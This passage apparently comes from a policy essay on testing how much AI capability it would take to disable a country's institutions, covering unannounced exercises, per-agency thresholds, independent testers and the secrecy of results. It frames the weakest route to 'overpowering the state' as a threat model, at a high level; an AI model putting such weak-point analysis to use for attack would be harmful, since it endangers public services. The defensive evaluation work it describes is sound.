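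Exercises test the people and decisions that connect these systems. Organisers might send a forged order to several army units, cut off one ministry's AI and see how long ministers take to agree on a response. They would record when someone first noticed the problem, when someone with authority acted and whether it worked. Some exercises should be unannounced, because if everyone knows the date, the most experienced staff will be at their desks.

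Combining these results into one national score would be a mistake. Suppose the measured thresholds are 200 for disabling the intelligence agency, 150 for the tax office and 60 for the army's payroll. Their average is about 137, but an attacker who goes after the payroll needs only 60. An exercise is probably the best way to find the easiest complete route to overpowering the state.

### Who could do it, and what secrecy prevents

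Developers know most about A and governments know most about D, so somebody has to combine their knowledge before a model is released. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, and in October it called for stronger public institutions to carry out such tests. A government's AI institute could run the models while its cybersecurity agency supplied realistic copies of ministries' systems. National auditors could check patch and recovery times, since they already examine departments' performance. A small country might need an ally to supply the testers.

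The people who decide whether to raise a threshold should have no stake in the decision. That rules out developers, and it also makes ministries poor judges of their own defences, because ministers want favourable assessments and officials fear blame. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Third parties could also assess a government's claims about its defences, provided they had clearance to see the evidence.

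Much of that evidence would have to stay secret, because attackers could use a published list of national thresholds to choose which countries to target and which model to use. Secrecy already affects the companies' thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the group it tracks most closely, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. Intelligence agencies may also know of a flaw in widely used software and keep it secret so they can spy on other countries. Testers who don't know about the flaw would overestimate their own country's threshold.

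A testing body could reveal less by announcing only whether a model had passed or failed against a country's essential services, and giving the reasons to a parliamentary committee in private. But if a developer then released the model in 40 countries and held it back in one, attackers would have a good idea where to look. The body could reduce that risk by recommending a single worldwide release date that gives the weakest countries time to repair their systems first, though every extra week would delay access to the model for defenders everywhere else.
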